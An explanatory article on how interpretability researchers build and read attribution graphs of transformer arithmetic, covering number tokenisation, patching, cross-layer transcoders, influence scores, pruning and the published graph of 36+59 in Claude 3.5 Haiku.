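# Graphs of how transformers do arithmetic internally

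## What does it mean to draw a model's arithmetic as a graph?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one piece at a time. Given "36+59=", a capable model answers "95" straight away, but the answer doesn't show how the model got it. Small sums like this are a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into terms a person can follow. Researchers trace which parts of the network affect which others on the way to "95" and draw the result as a graph, in the mathematical sense of nodes joined by edges, not a chart with axes. Reading one requires some knowledge of the parts, how the model receives a number, and what counts as evidence for an edge.

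### From "36+59=" to "95" in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of them that a lot of later interpretability work follows.

The model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. For example, "36+59=" might become "36", "+", "59" and "=". The model looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so its value at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

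The stream at "=" starts with no information about 36 or 59, and attention heads bring that information in. A head at "=" gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, then adds a weighted sum of what it reads there to the stream at "=". If xⱼ is the stream at position j, the head adds Wₒ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wᵥ xⱼ to the stream at position i. The weights Aᵢⱼ determine where the information comes from, while the matrices Wᵥ and Wₒ determine what the head copies and how it writes it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable, which matters because some graphs show what a head moved but not why it gave each position the weight it did.

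The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) follows the heads in each layer and works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back. Heads and MLP alternate through all the model's layers, 96 in GPT-3. At the end, the model multiplies the stream at "=" by an unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the calculation has worked, "95" has the highest probability.

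With all its layers removed, the model could predict the next token only from the current one, so after "=" it would make the same prediction whatever the sum was. All the arithmetic therefore has to come from attention heads that gather the operands and later parts that combine them.

All of this happens in a single forward pass, without the model writing anything down. The intermediate results exist only as activations, the numerical values that the model's internal parts take during the pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and describes such steps as taking place "in its head". In chain of thought, by contrast, a model writes its working as text and reads it in later passes.

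### One token or two digits

Some models would split the prompt into different tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen as splitting numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) points out the more important difference, which is in the output. A model with multi-digit tokens must produce all of "95" in one pass. A model with single-digit tokens produces only the "9" in that pass, then reads it as part of the text when producing the "5" in the next. For this sum, the first pass is arguably harder because the model has to add the carry from 6+9 to the 8 from 3+5 to get "9", while the second pass needs only the last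 digit of 6+9. Researchers usually draw a graph for one output token, so the graph of "95" covers the whole calculation in the multi-digit model, while a graph of "9" covers only part of it in the single-digit model.

Some evidence suggests that the internals differ accordingly. Baeumel and colleagues ran three-digit sums through Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, and looked for MLP neurons whose activity distinguished between the sub-sums in each column. Information about the operands had reached the last token position by layer 28. From that layer to the final one, 70 to 90% of neurons per layer responded to the hundreds column, which is the digit the model has to write first. Many neurons responded to the tens column up to layer 31, but few did after that, and none responded to the units. They suggest that the tens neurons check for a carry, but this is still a guess because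 the prompts contained no carries.

Longer numbers add another complication. Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. Which token holds the hundreds digit therefore depends on the length of the number, even though addition has to line up digits by place value. *Tokenization counts* (2024) measured the effect of grouping direction in two older models by adding commas to the numbers, which forces the groups to run from the right. Without any change to the models, accuracy on its arithmetic task rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

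The choice of tokens also affects what a model learns about numbers. In one experiment in *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learned six-digit addition with one of two tokenisers. The number embeddings came to encode remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 when the tokeniser split numbers into three-digit chunks, but encoded none of these when most six-digit numbers were single tokens. Findings about how a transformer represents 59 therefore partly reflect its tokeniser.

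### Nodes, edges and interventions

A transformer is already a graph. Every layer writes to the same stream, so whatever one part adds can reach every later layer, and a drawing of all the connections would be too dense to read. To draw a useful graph, researchers choose what a node should stand for and find the few edges that matter to the answer. A subset of parts and connections that carries out a given task is called a circuit.

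Drawing an edge between two parts of a model means claiming that if the first had behaved differently, the second would have too. Much of the evidence about numbers inside models is weaker than that. Some of it comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Convergent Evolution* reports linear probes on GPT-2's embeddings for numbers below 1,000, scored with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 100% for perfect agreement. The probe for the last digit reached 99.9% and the one for odd or even 99.4%, while the probe for the remainder on division by 7 did no better than chance. The embeddings therefore encode the last digit, but the experiment involved no addition, and the embedding of "59" is the same vector in a sum, a page number or a street address. An activation can track a number accurately and still be a by-product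 that no later layer reads, or it can serve some other task.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change an activation while the model runs and compare the new output with the one their hypothesis predicts. They can remove a part's contribution, which is called ablation, or replace it with the value the same part took on another prompt, which is called patching.

Earlier studies had used probes to recover single digits from the residual stream, even in models that read "347" as one token, but had not tested whether the model calculates with those digits. Baeumel and colleagues used patching to test this. They picked out MLP neurons in Llama 3 8B that seemed to handle the units column, ran the model on 347+231, which makes 578, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from 261+512, which makes 773. If the neurons do handle the units column, the answer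 should keep the hundreds and tens of 578 and take the last digit of 773, giving 573, which is what the model answered.

This patch moved the model to the exact predicted number in 51% of 200 pairs of additions. That is far too specific to be an accident, but in about half the cases the patch was not enough. A narrow intervention is stronger evidence than a broad one. The same team patched the hundreds group in Gemma 2 9B and raised the probability of the other sum's digit by about 91 percentage points, a much bigger effect. Yet they call this test "somewhat trivial", since the group contains most of the neurons in each layer, and replacing that many is bound to change the answer.

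### Graphs of components, graphs of features, and plots of numbers

The coarsest graphs show whole attention heads and MLPs. Two general-purpose displays, neither made for arithmetic, show roughly what such graphs look like.

The older tool, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), draws the state of the residual stream at each position and depth as a node, and the heads and MLPs that change it as edges. It works backwards from the predicted token, keeping only edges whose contribution passes a threshold the user sets. Clicking an edge shows the individual heads or neurons behind it and the tokens they promote or suppress. One of the published examples is numerical. It uses OPT-125m, a small open model, and a sentence about a war that began in 1732. The display shows the MLP in layer 10 promoting tokens greater than 32 for the year the war ended.

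The tool computes importances from the values of an ordinary forward pass, so it can run about a hundred times faster than patching, which needs a new pass for every part tested. Unlike patching, it doesn't change any part of the model to see the effect. An edge in its graph records a contribution to the sum in the residual stream, but testing whether the prediction depended on that contribution still requires an intervention.

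*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) draws a grid and a Sankey diagram. The grid has a column for each token position and a row for each layer, and each cell shows the vocabulary token that the residual stream most resembles at that point. The Sankey diagram is a flow chart of the attention, MLP and residual connections, with wider bands where more flows. Band widths are calculated from the lengths of vectors. For instance, the share credited to an attention block is the length of the vector it adds, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the stream it adds to.

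In their worked example, the researchers asked Mistral 7B Instruct to reverse 13843234, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position of the first wrong digit, the grid showed the correct "8" in the MLP output around layer 29, but the "3" remained in the stream. In the Sankey diagram, that MLP accounted for 1.7% of the flow, compared with at least 1.8% for the others in the layer. When the researchers injected an "8" into the stream, the model put the two digits in the right order but then added an extra 3 at the end.

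The grid is suggestive, but the other evidence is weak. A tenth of a percentage point is too small to show much about what caused the mistake, and a long vector can point in a direction that no later part of the model reads. The injection wrote an 8 into the residual stream, which was likely to produce an 8 whatever had caused the mistake.

A graph's nodes can also be smaller than whole components. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller nodes because a single MLP takes part in many unrelated tasks. Most individual neurons also respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second, sparse network to imitate the MLPs with learned units called features, only a few of which are active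 at once. A feature often stands for something a person can name, such as a sum that ends in 5. These features are the nodes of their attribution graphs. The graphs are easier to read, but their nodes belong to an imitation of the model, so any claim about the original must be tested by intervening on the original.

Some pictures of a model's arithmetic have no edges. A researcher takes the model's vectors for many different numbers, projects them into two or three dimensions and looks at the shape, which for some models is a circle or a helix. These plots often appear next to graphs of the same sums, since both seem to explain how the model adds. A plot shows how numbers are arranged relative to one another at one point in the network, but not what happens to them next. In a joint review of circuit research on the Neuronpedia website, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues argue that representations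 alone cannot explain how a model does something. They also acknowledge the limits of the graphs, which they compare to execution traces. A graph of 57+39 follows one calculation through the network and does not directly show how the model computes x+y for any x and y. A plot of a hundred numbers covers many inputs but leaves out the steps of the calculation, so a plot and a graph can look different without contradicting each other.

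### Why arithmetic

Ameisen and colleagues say they chose small sums because these are among the simplest things that most language models and most adults do competently. A better reason is that only 10,000 sums a + b have both operands between 0 and 99, so a researcher can run every one and record the activity of a neuron or feature in a grid with a on one axis and b on the other. Within that range, this operand plot completely describes how the feature responds. Lindsey and colleagues also trace a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature can't be described as completely, because nobody can list all the sentences in which it might become active.

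Every sum also has one right answer, and a hypothesis can predict the exact wrong answer that an intervention on the sum should produce. The 573 above is convincing because it matched such a prediction, whereas a patch that merely damaged the model could have produced almost any output.

People can list possible methods of addition before they look inside a model. A model could add column by column and carry, as children learn to. It could store all 10,000 results. It could combine a rough estimate of the total with an exact last digit, or represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation. Done correctly, each method gives 95 for 36+59 and the right answer for every other pair, so a test score can't show which one a model uses. But the methods require different intermediate computations, so disturbing the network at a particular point should produce different wrong answers depending on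 the method.

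## How is the graph of one calculation built?

Telling these methods apart requires finding the intermediate steps of the calculation, in units small enough for a person to name. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to do this in March 2025. They first train a network to imitate the model's MLPs, which takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once per model. They can then draw a graph for any prompt. They run the prompt, calculate how much each unit of the imitation contributed to later ones, and discard most of the result so that the graph is small enough to read. They check the graph by intervening in the original model.

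### A readable substitute for the MLPs

The MLPs make the graph hard to build. An attention head is linear once its attention weights are fixed, so doubling its input doubles its output. But an MLP applies a nonlinear function to every neuron, and any concept a person could name usually involves many neurons.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the problem this causes. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames comes before an MLP, and patching on one prompt shows that it activates another feature after the MLP. This one experiment can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames would do so on a different prompt, because the neurons in between respond differently to every input.

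Their remedy is the transcoder, an idea that earlier researchers had proposed but not explored. It is a network with one hidden layer, much wider than the MLP it imitates. Given the same input, it should produce the same output, but with only a few hidden units active at a time. Those units are the features. In formulas:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + b′

Here x is the vector the MLP reads from the residual stream, and z is the list of feature activations. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each feature has its own row in the matrix E, called its encoder vector, which determines what the feature responds to. It also has a column in the matrix D, its decoder vector, which is what it adds to the output when active. The terms b and b′ are learned constants. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

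‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first part is the squared distance between the real output and the imitation. The second is the sum of the activations, which makes training favour solutions where most of them are zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two parts.

Sparse autoencoders, an older and better-known tool, also produce features, but they learn to reproduce the same vector they read. Their features describe what the model represents at one point and leave the MLP's calculation as it was. A transcoder replaces that calculation, so the effect of feature i on a later feature j at the same token has a simple form:

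zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

This is the activation zᵢ of feature i multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector dᵢ and the encoder vector eⱼ of the later feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the prompt. The dot product is fixed for the two features, so it is the same for Polish and English surnames.

The features are of little use unless people can tell what they stand for. Dunefsky's team looked at 50 random transcoder features and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others. The sample is small and comes from one layer of one model, but the result suggests that imitating the calculation doesn't make features harder to interpret.

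### Features that write to several layers

Dunefsky and colleagues train a separate transcoder for each MLP. This produces long graphs because models write the same information at several layers. In many models the residual stream's vector gets longer from layer to layer, so anything an early layer wrote becomes a smaller part of it unless later layers write it again. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path in which every feature represents Copenhagen.

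Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead. A CLT feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

The vector xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, Eₖ is the encoder matrix for that layer, and aₖ holds the activations of its features. JumpReLU works like ReLU, except that it sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer l, ŷₗ, is a sum over all layers up to l, where Dₖₗ is the decoder matrix that layer-k features use to write to layer l.

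The training loss again has two parts:

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ)

Here yₗ is the true MLP output at layer l, so the first part adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers. The second part sums a penalty over all features. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty hardly grows when an already strong feature becomes stronger. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than to a total of their activations. The constant c sets how soon tanh levels off. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Without it, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

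The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. The largest for the team's small 18-layer research model has 10 million, of which 88 are active. The team estimates that training a CLT of 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and training one of 5 million on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours.

With a CLT, the seven Copenhagen steps collapse into features in layer 1. On a similar analogy prompt, the path from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter graph is much easier to follow, but it may be less true to the model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other through the layers. The team acknowledges that if the original model does this too, the CLT graph hides it.

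### Fitting the substitute to one prompt

The replacement model uses CLT features in place of all the original model's MLPs. When it runs on its own, small errors in early layers feed into later ones, so it drifts away from the original. The best version for the 18-layer model gives the same top answer as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. If the replacement gave a different answer, a graph of its calculation would not help explain how the original got 95.

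The team therefore builds a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. They run the prompt through the original model, record the attention patterns, and hold them fixed. Before a component reads the stream, the model normalises the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. This divisor depends on everything in the vector, so the team also freezes it at its recorded value. Finally, they subtract the CLT's output from the true MLP output at every layer and token position, and add the difference back as a constant called the error term.

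The local replacement model is now built to give exactly the same logits as the original on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the mechanism is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may be inaccurate further away.

The remaining computation is then linear except for each feature's own threshold. But because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why a head attended to "36".

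### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of nodes: each token's embedding, each active feature at each token position, each error term, and the likely next tokens, which are the output nodes.

An edge from a source s to a target t has the size

aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is the "virtual weight", the amount that one unit of activation in s adds to the input of t. For two features this weight is

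wₛₜ = Σₗ dₛₗᵀ Jₗ eₜ

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads. The vector dₛₗ is what s writes to layer l, and eₜ is the encoder vector of t. If the two features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, Jₗ drops out, leaving the dot product from the earlier transcoder work, summed over layers.

The matrix Jₗ (a Jacobian) accounts for all the routes through the frozen model from the place where s writes to the place where t reads, except those through other features, which have their own edges. At each layer along a route, the information either stays where it is in the residual stream or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and by the matrices that determine what the head copies. For example, the edge between a feature at "36" that responds to numbers ending in 6 and a later feature at "=" combines the contributions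 of every attention head that moved the information between them.

Since all the routes are linear, the input to a feature before its threshold is exactly the sum of the edges arriving at it:

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

An edge of 3 into a feature whose total input is 4 therefore has a definite meaning, unlike a band width based on vector lengths. Error nodes are the exception. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph doesn't show where their contributions come from.

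The software computes the edges with one backward pass through the model for each target node, which gives all of that node's inputs at once. Ameisen's team says this is essentially the procedure of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer features. The earlier method started from one feature, kept its strongest contributors, then did the same for each of those. This can drop a node early if it matters through many weak routes. The newer method calculates the graph first and then evaluates each node by its total effect.

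### Influence

A feature with no direct edge to "95" may still be essential, because it activates other features that have one. To measure this indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. They then follow these shares along every path to the output.

In an invented example, far smaller than any real graph, the tokens "6" and "9" both feed a feature f. Feature f feeds the output and a second feature, g. An error node also feeds g, and g feeds the output.

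| Edge | Size | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| "6" → f | 2 | 0.5 |
| "9" → f | 2 | 0.5 |
| f → g | 3 | 0.75 |
| error → g | 1 | 0.25 |
| g → output | 4 | 0.8 |
| f → output | 1 | 0.2 |

The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. Node g has only one path, so its influence is 0.8. Feature f has a direct path of strength 0.2 and a path through g of strength 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, so its influence is also 0.8. Counting only direct edges would make f look a quarter as important as g. Each of the two tokens supplies half of f's input, so each has an influence of 0.4. The error node's influence is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

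A real graph has far too many paths to list, but matrices do the same job. Put the shares into a table A, with a row for each target and a column for each source (this A has nothing to do with attention weights). Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ gives the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix B is the total:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum always ends because information in the network only moves forward. In the example it stops at A³ because no path is longer than three steps. The output's row of B contains the influences calculated above. When a graph has several output tokens, the software averages their rows, weighting each by its token's probability.

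Because the calculation takes absolute values, a node's influence measures how much it matters but not whether it supports or opposes the answer. If the edge from f to the output were −1 instead of 1, f would work against the answer, but its influence would still be 0.8.

Two scores summarise how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from the input tokens rather than from error nodes. In the example it is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's immediate input that doesn't come from errors, weighted by the node's influence. Feature f and the output have no errors among their inputs, while g gets a quarter of its input from one. If the output has a weight of 1, the score is (0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 + 1 × 1) / 2.6, or about 0.92.

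The small model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, a CLT graph and a per-layer graph had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT graph had a higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37). This is probably because paths in the per-layer graph have more steps, and each step loses something to errors.

### Cutting the graph down

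Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence. It then ranks the edges between those nodes in a similar way and keeps the top ones until they account for about 98% of the edges' total influence. This usually leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

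Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on one real graph, for a prompt in which the small model completes an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

From the top row to the bottom, the graph loses almost nine-tenths of its nodes but only a third of its completeness. That is a good tradeoff for the reader, but at the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the nodes comes from errors or from parts of the graph that have been removed. The team says it chose the thresholds by hand and that they are arbitrary.

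For these scores, a deleted node has to count as unexplained. According to the joint review on Neuronpedia by Lindsey and colleagues, when the software removes a feature, it adds the feature's outgoing contributions to those of the error node at the same layer and token. If someone removed g from the invented example, the output would receive 4 from an error node and 1 from f, and the replacement score would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. The review also recommends reducing the number of features partly in training and partly by pruning. In its tests on GPT-2, the best results came from transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have.

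### Reading and grouping the features

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers explore it in an interactive display. Clicking a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it and those it contributes most to. The display also shows passages of text in which the node's feature was most active, and the tokens the feature makes more or less likely. Researchers use this information to choose a label. They can also pin the nodes that seem important, and the display draws these separately as a smaller graph.

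Features in early layers are often easy to label because they respond to one particular word. Late-layer features often promote one particular token, which gives them labels such as "say DAG". Features in the middle layers are harder to label. For arithmetic, researchers can also look at operand plots, which help them avoid mislabelling features. When Ameisen and colleagues used text passages alone, they made numerous mistakes, such as labelling a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" as one for "the sum ends in 5". The two look alike in text because a 5 follows either way, but they are different steps in a calculation, since the second would also respond to 2 + 3.

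Many features in a graph do nearly the same thing. For example, the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features respond to the word "Digital", each in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers put the three features in one box, called a supernode. The arrows between boxes are averages of the edges between their members, with more weight for members that get most of their input from outside their own box.

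Grouping features is a matter of judgement. The team looked for features that promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried automatic clustering, but found that no automatic method covered every case. Some grouping is unavoidable because the features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. For example, the team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

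### Testing the result on the original model

Researchers usually test a finished graph by changing a supernode in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its contribution at every layer risks counting the same effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with what they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold them at those values. After the last layer in the range, the model runs normally, except that its attention patterns stay frozen.

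Suppose the graph has a chain in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes the answer. If a researcher suppresses A and B weakens, that proves very little, because the edge from A to B is a linear effect of A's decoder on B's encoder, and with attention frozen the test is almost certain to confirm it. Checking whether C and the answer also weaken is more informative. They did in the acronym example, where suppressing the "Digital" features weakened the features for saying an initial D and those for saying "DA".

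The researchers also choose how strongly to change the features. Setting features to zero often has too little effect to change the answer, so they usually flip the sign instead. Even that can be too weak. For example, the "say _A" supernode in the acronym graph contains a single feature, and flipping it barely affected the answer until they used five times the strength. They think the features they change capture only part of the mechanism. They also chose the range of layers that had the largest effect on the answer, which makes a positive result easier to get. These tests can confirm roughly what a supernode does, but not the sizes of individual edges.

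### Tools that anyone can use

Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can read its published graphs but can't make new ones. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free library for making graphs of open models. The library builds a graph from a prompt, prunes it, displays it interactively and runs interventions. By default, it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. Earlier open software for feature circuits needed a dataset of prompts and a measure of success, and covered models only up to 2 billion parameters.

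The main limit is that someone has to have trained transcoders for the model. In November 2025, ready-made sets existed for three families:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | no |

Per-layer sets take less compute to train, since a CLT needs a decoder for every later layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs gave better replacement scores, though not dramatically so, even with the same number of parameters.

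To show the whole procedure, Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B. The graph contained a group of "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and a second graph, for Oakland, contained a "California" group. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their normal activation. The probability of "Austin" dropped from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer with 30%, as predicted. The result shows that these features can determine the answer, but it is weaker evidence about how much they contribute at ordinary strength, because the California features were set so far above their normal activation.

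People can make graphs without writing code on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the features of language models. In June 2025 its graph tool supported only Gemma 2 2B, and by November it also supported Qwen 3 4B. A user types a prompt, gets a graph within seconds, and can then group and label its nodes and share the result as a link. Researchers can also upload graphs made with other software or other models.

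Neuronpedia suggests labels written by a language model. Labelling programs previously used only the tokens on which a feature was active. For a Gemma feature that was active just before the number 8, this method produced the label "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neuronpedia's developer changed the method in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) by also giving the labelling model a list of the tokens that come next, and the feature's label became "say 8".

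### Automating the grouping

Labelling individual features is now largely automatic, but sorting them into supernodes can still take a researcher an hour or two per graph. Two projects from 2026 tried to automate the sorting.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups nodes by what they do in the graph. Its nodes are the model's own MLP neurons, though the method would also work for transcoder features. For each neuron, it calculates how much of the activation comes from each input token and how much the neuron raises or lowers each likely output. Comparing two neurons on each list gives two similarities, p and q, with negative values set to zero. The combined similarity is 2pq/(p + q), averaged over prompts. This is zero if either p or q is zero, so two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions don't count as similar. A clustering algorithm then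 forms the groups, and a language model describes them.

When the formula was used to form 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. On questions about state capitals, ADAG found sensible groups in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with no human help except in choosing the number of groups. Switching off the group it had labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

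Arora and colleagues also tested the descriptions by having a second model predict the groups' measured behaviour from them. For inputs, descriptions by an expert and by the language model did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. For effects on the output, the language model's descriptions scored higher, at 0.81 to the expert's 0.65. The language model probably owes some of that lead to having written 20 descriptions each time, with only the best-scoring one counted.

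*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a much simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini sorts a list of feature descriptions into groups. The model forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, then merges or drops groups that don't help. This costs 3 to 6 cents for a graph of about 80 nodes and around 60 cents for one of about 585.

The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It succeeded 81% of the time for the automatic groups and 67% for the human ones. This test favours the automatic method, which had used the descriptions to sort the features. A second test used text that activates the features instead, and both kinds of group scored 82%. For 97 of 100 questions about capitals of states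 and countries, the automatic method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas".

Patel and colleagues' method falls short on arithmetic. When they tried it on sums, they found the labels too coarse to capture the structure that researchers already knew was there. They give the labelling model only short text-based descriptions, with no information about a feature's layer, token position or edges. Ameisen's team used the same kind of evidence when it mistook a 6-plus-9 feature for one representing sums ending in 5, and it needed operand plots to correct the mistake.

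## What does the graph of 36 + 59 show?

The graph of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel calculations. One gives the last digit, 5. Others estimate the size of the sum with varying precision. Together, the last digit and the estimates give 95. Ameisen and colleagues published the graph in March 2025, and Lindsey and colleagues, largely the same team, discussed it again in a companion paper.

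The full prompt was "calc: 36+59=". Haiku doesn't need the "calc:" prefix, but the team's 18-layer research model does much better with it, and using the same prompt for both models makes them comparable. Haiku's top answer was correct on every sum tested, and the smaller model's was correct on 98.6%. Both models have the same families of features, but the published diagram is of Haiku because its patterns are clearer.

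### Reading an operand plot

Most of the calculation happens at "=", where the model has to produce the answer. To study the features active there, Ameisen's team ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and drew each feature's activity as an operand plot. A companion plot shows which numbers the feature directly promotes as answers. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already drawn operand plots for individual neurons.

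Different conditions on a and b produce different patterns in the grid. The table shows the patterns for idealised features, which are sharper than those of real features, and the number of sums that would activate each feature.

| Condition | Pattern in the plot | Sums that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| a is 36 | one stripe | 100 |
| b ends in 9 | parallel stripes, ten apart | 1,000 |
| a ends in 6 and b ends in 9 | a grid of separate points | 100 |
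| a is within 5 of 36 and b is within 5 of 60 | a square patch | 121 |
| a + b is 95 | one thin diagonal | 96 |
| a + b is between 87 and 97 | a thick diagonal band | 1,023 |
| a + b ends in 5 | thin diagonals, ten apart | 1,000 |

A horizontal or vertical stripe means that the feature depends on only one operand. A diagonal means that it depends on the sum, because moving one cell along the diagonal raises one operand by one and lowers the other by one, which leaves the sum unchanged. A grid of points means that it depends on the last digits of both operands.

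The plots also distinguish the 6-plus-9 feature from the feature for sums ending in 5. The team had confused the two when working from text. Every point on the 6-plus-9 grid lies on a diagonal for sums ending in 5, but some points on those diagonals, such as 32+63, are not on the grid.

Text examples also made it hard for Ameisen and colleagues to tell apart rough-size features of different widths. They couldn't always tell whether a feature responded to only a few numbers or just seemed to because those numbers were common in the text. The grid contains every sum exactly once, so common numbers can't dominate it.

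Plotting every pair of operands only works when the operands are small. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, studied small transformers trained on addition and subtraction questions of 5 to 15 digits. Even for two five-digit operands, a complete grid would have 10 billion cells. For two-digit sums, the plots fully describe a feature only at the "=" in this one kind of prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6-and-9 feature active in other kinds of text, including tables and citations.

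### Three paths to the answer

The graph starts at the operand tokens, where features represent each number's exact value, last digit and approximate size. Attention heads then carry this information to the "=" token.

The features at "=" differ in what they do and in how precise they are. Ameisen's team assigned them three roles, labelling them by hand:

- "Add" features respond to one operand, for example "add something ending in 9".
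- Lookup-table features respond to a combination, for example one operand ending in 6 and the other in 9.
- "Sum" features respond to a property of the total, for example that it ends in 5.

Within each role, some features depend on exact digits and others only on rough size. In the labels, an underscore stands for any digit or digits and a tilde means "approximately", so "_6" is a number ending in 6 and "~92" is a number near 92.

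The last-digit path is the easiest to follow. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds the feature "add something ending in 9". That feature, combined with the information that the other operand ends in 6, activates the lookup-table feature "_6 + _9", which feeds "sum = _5".

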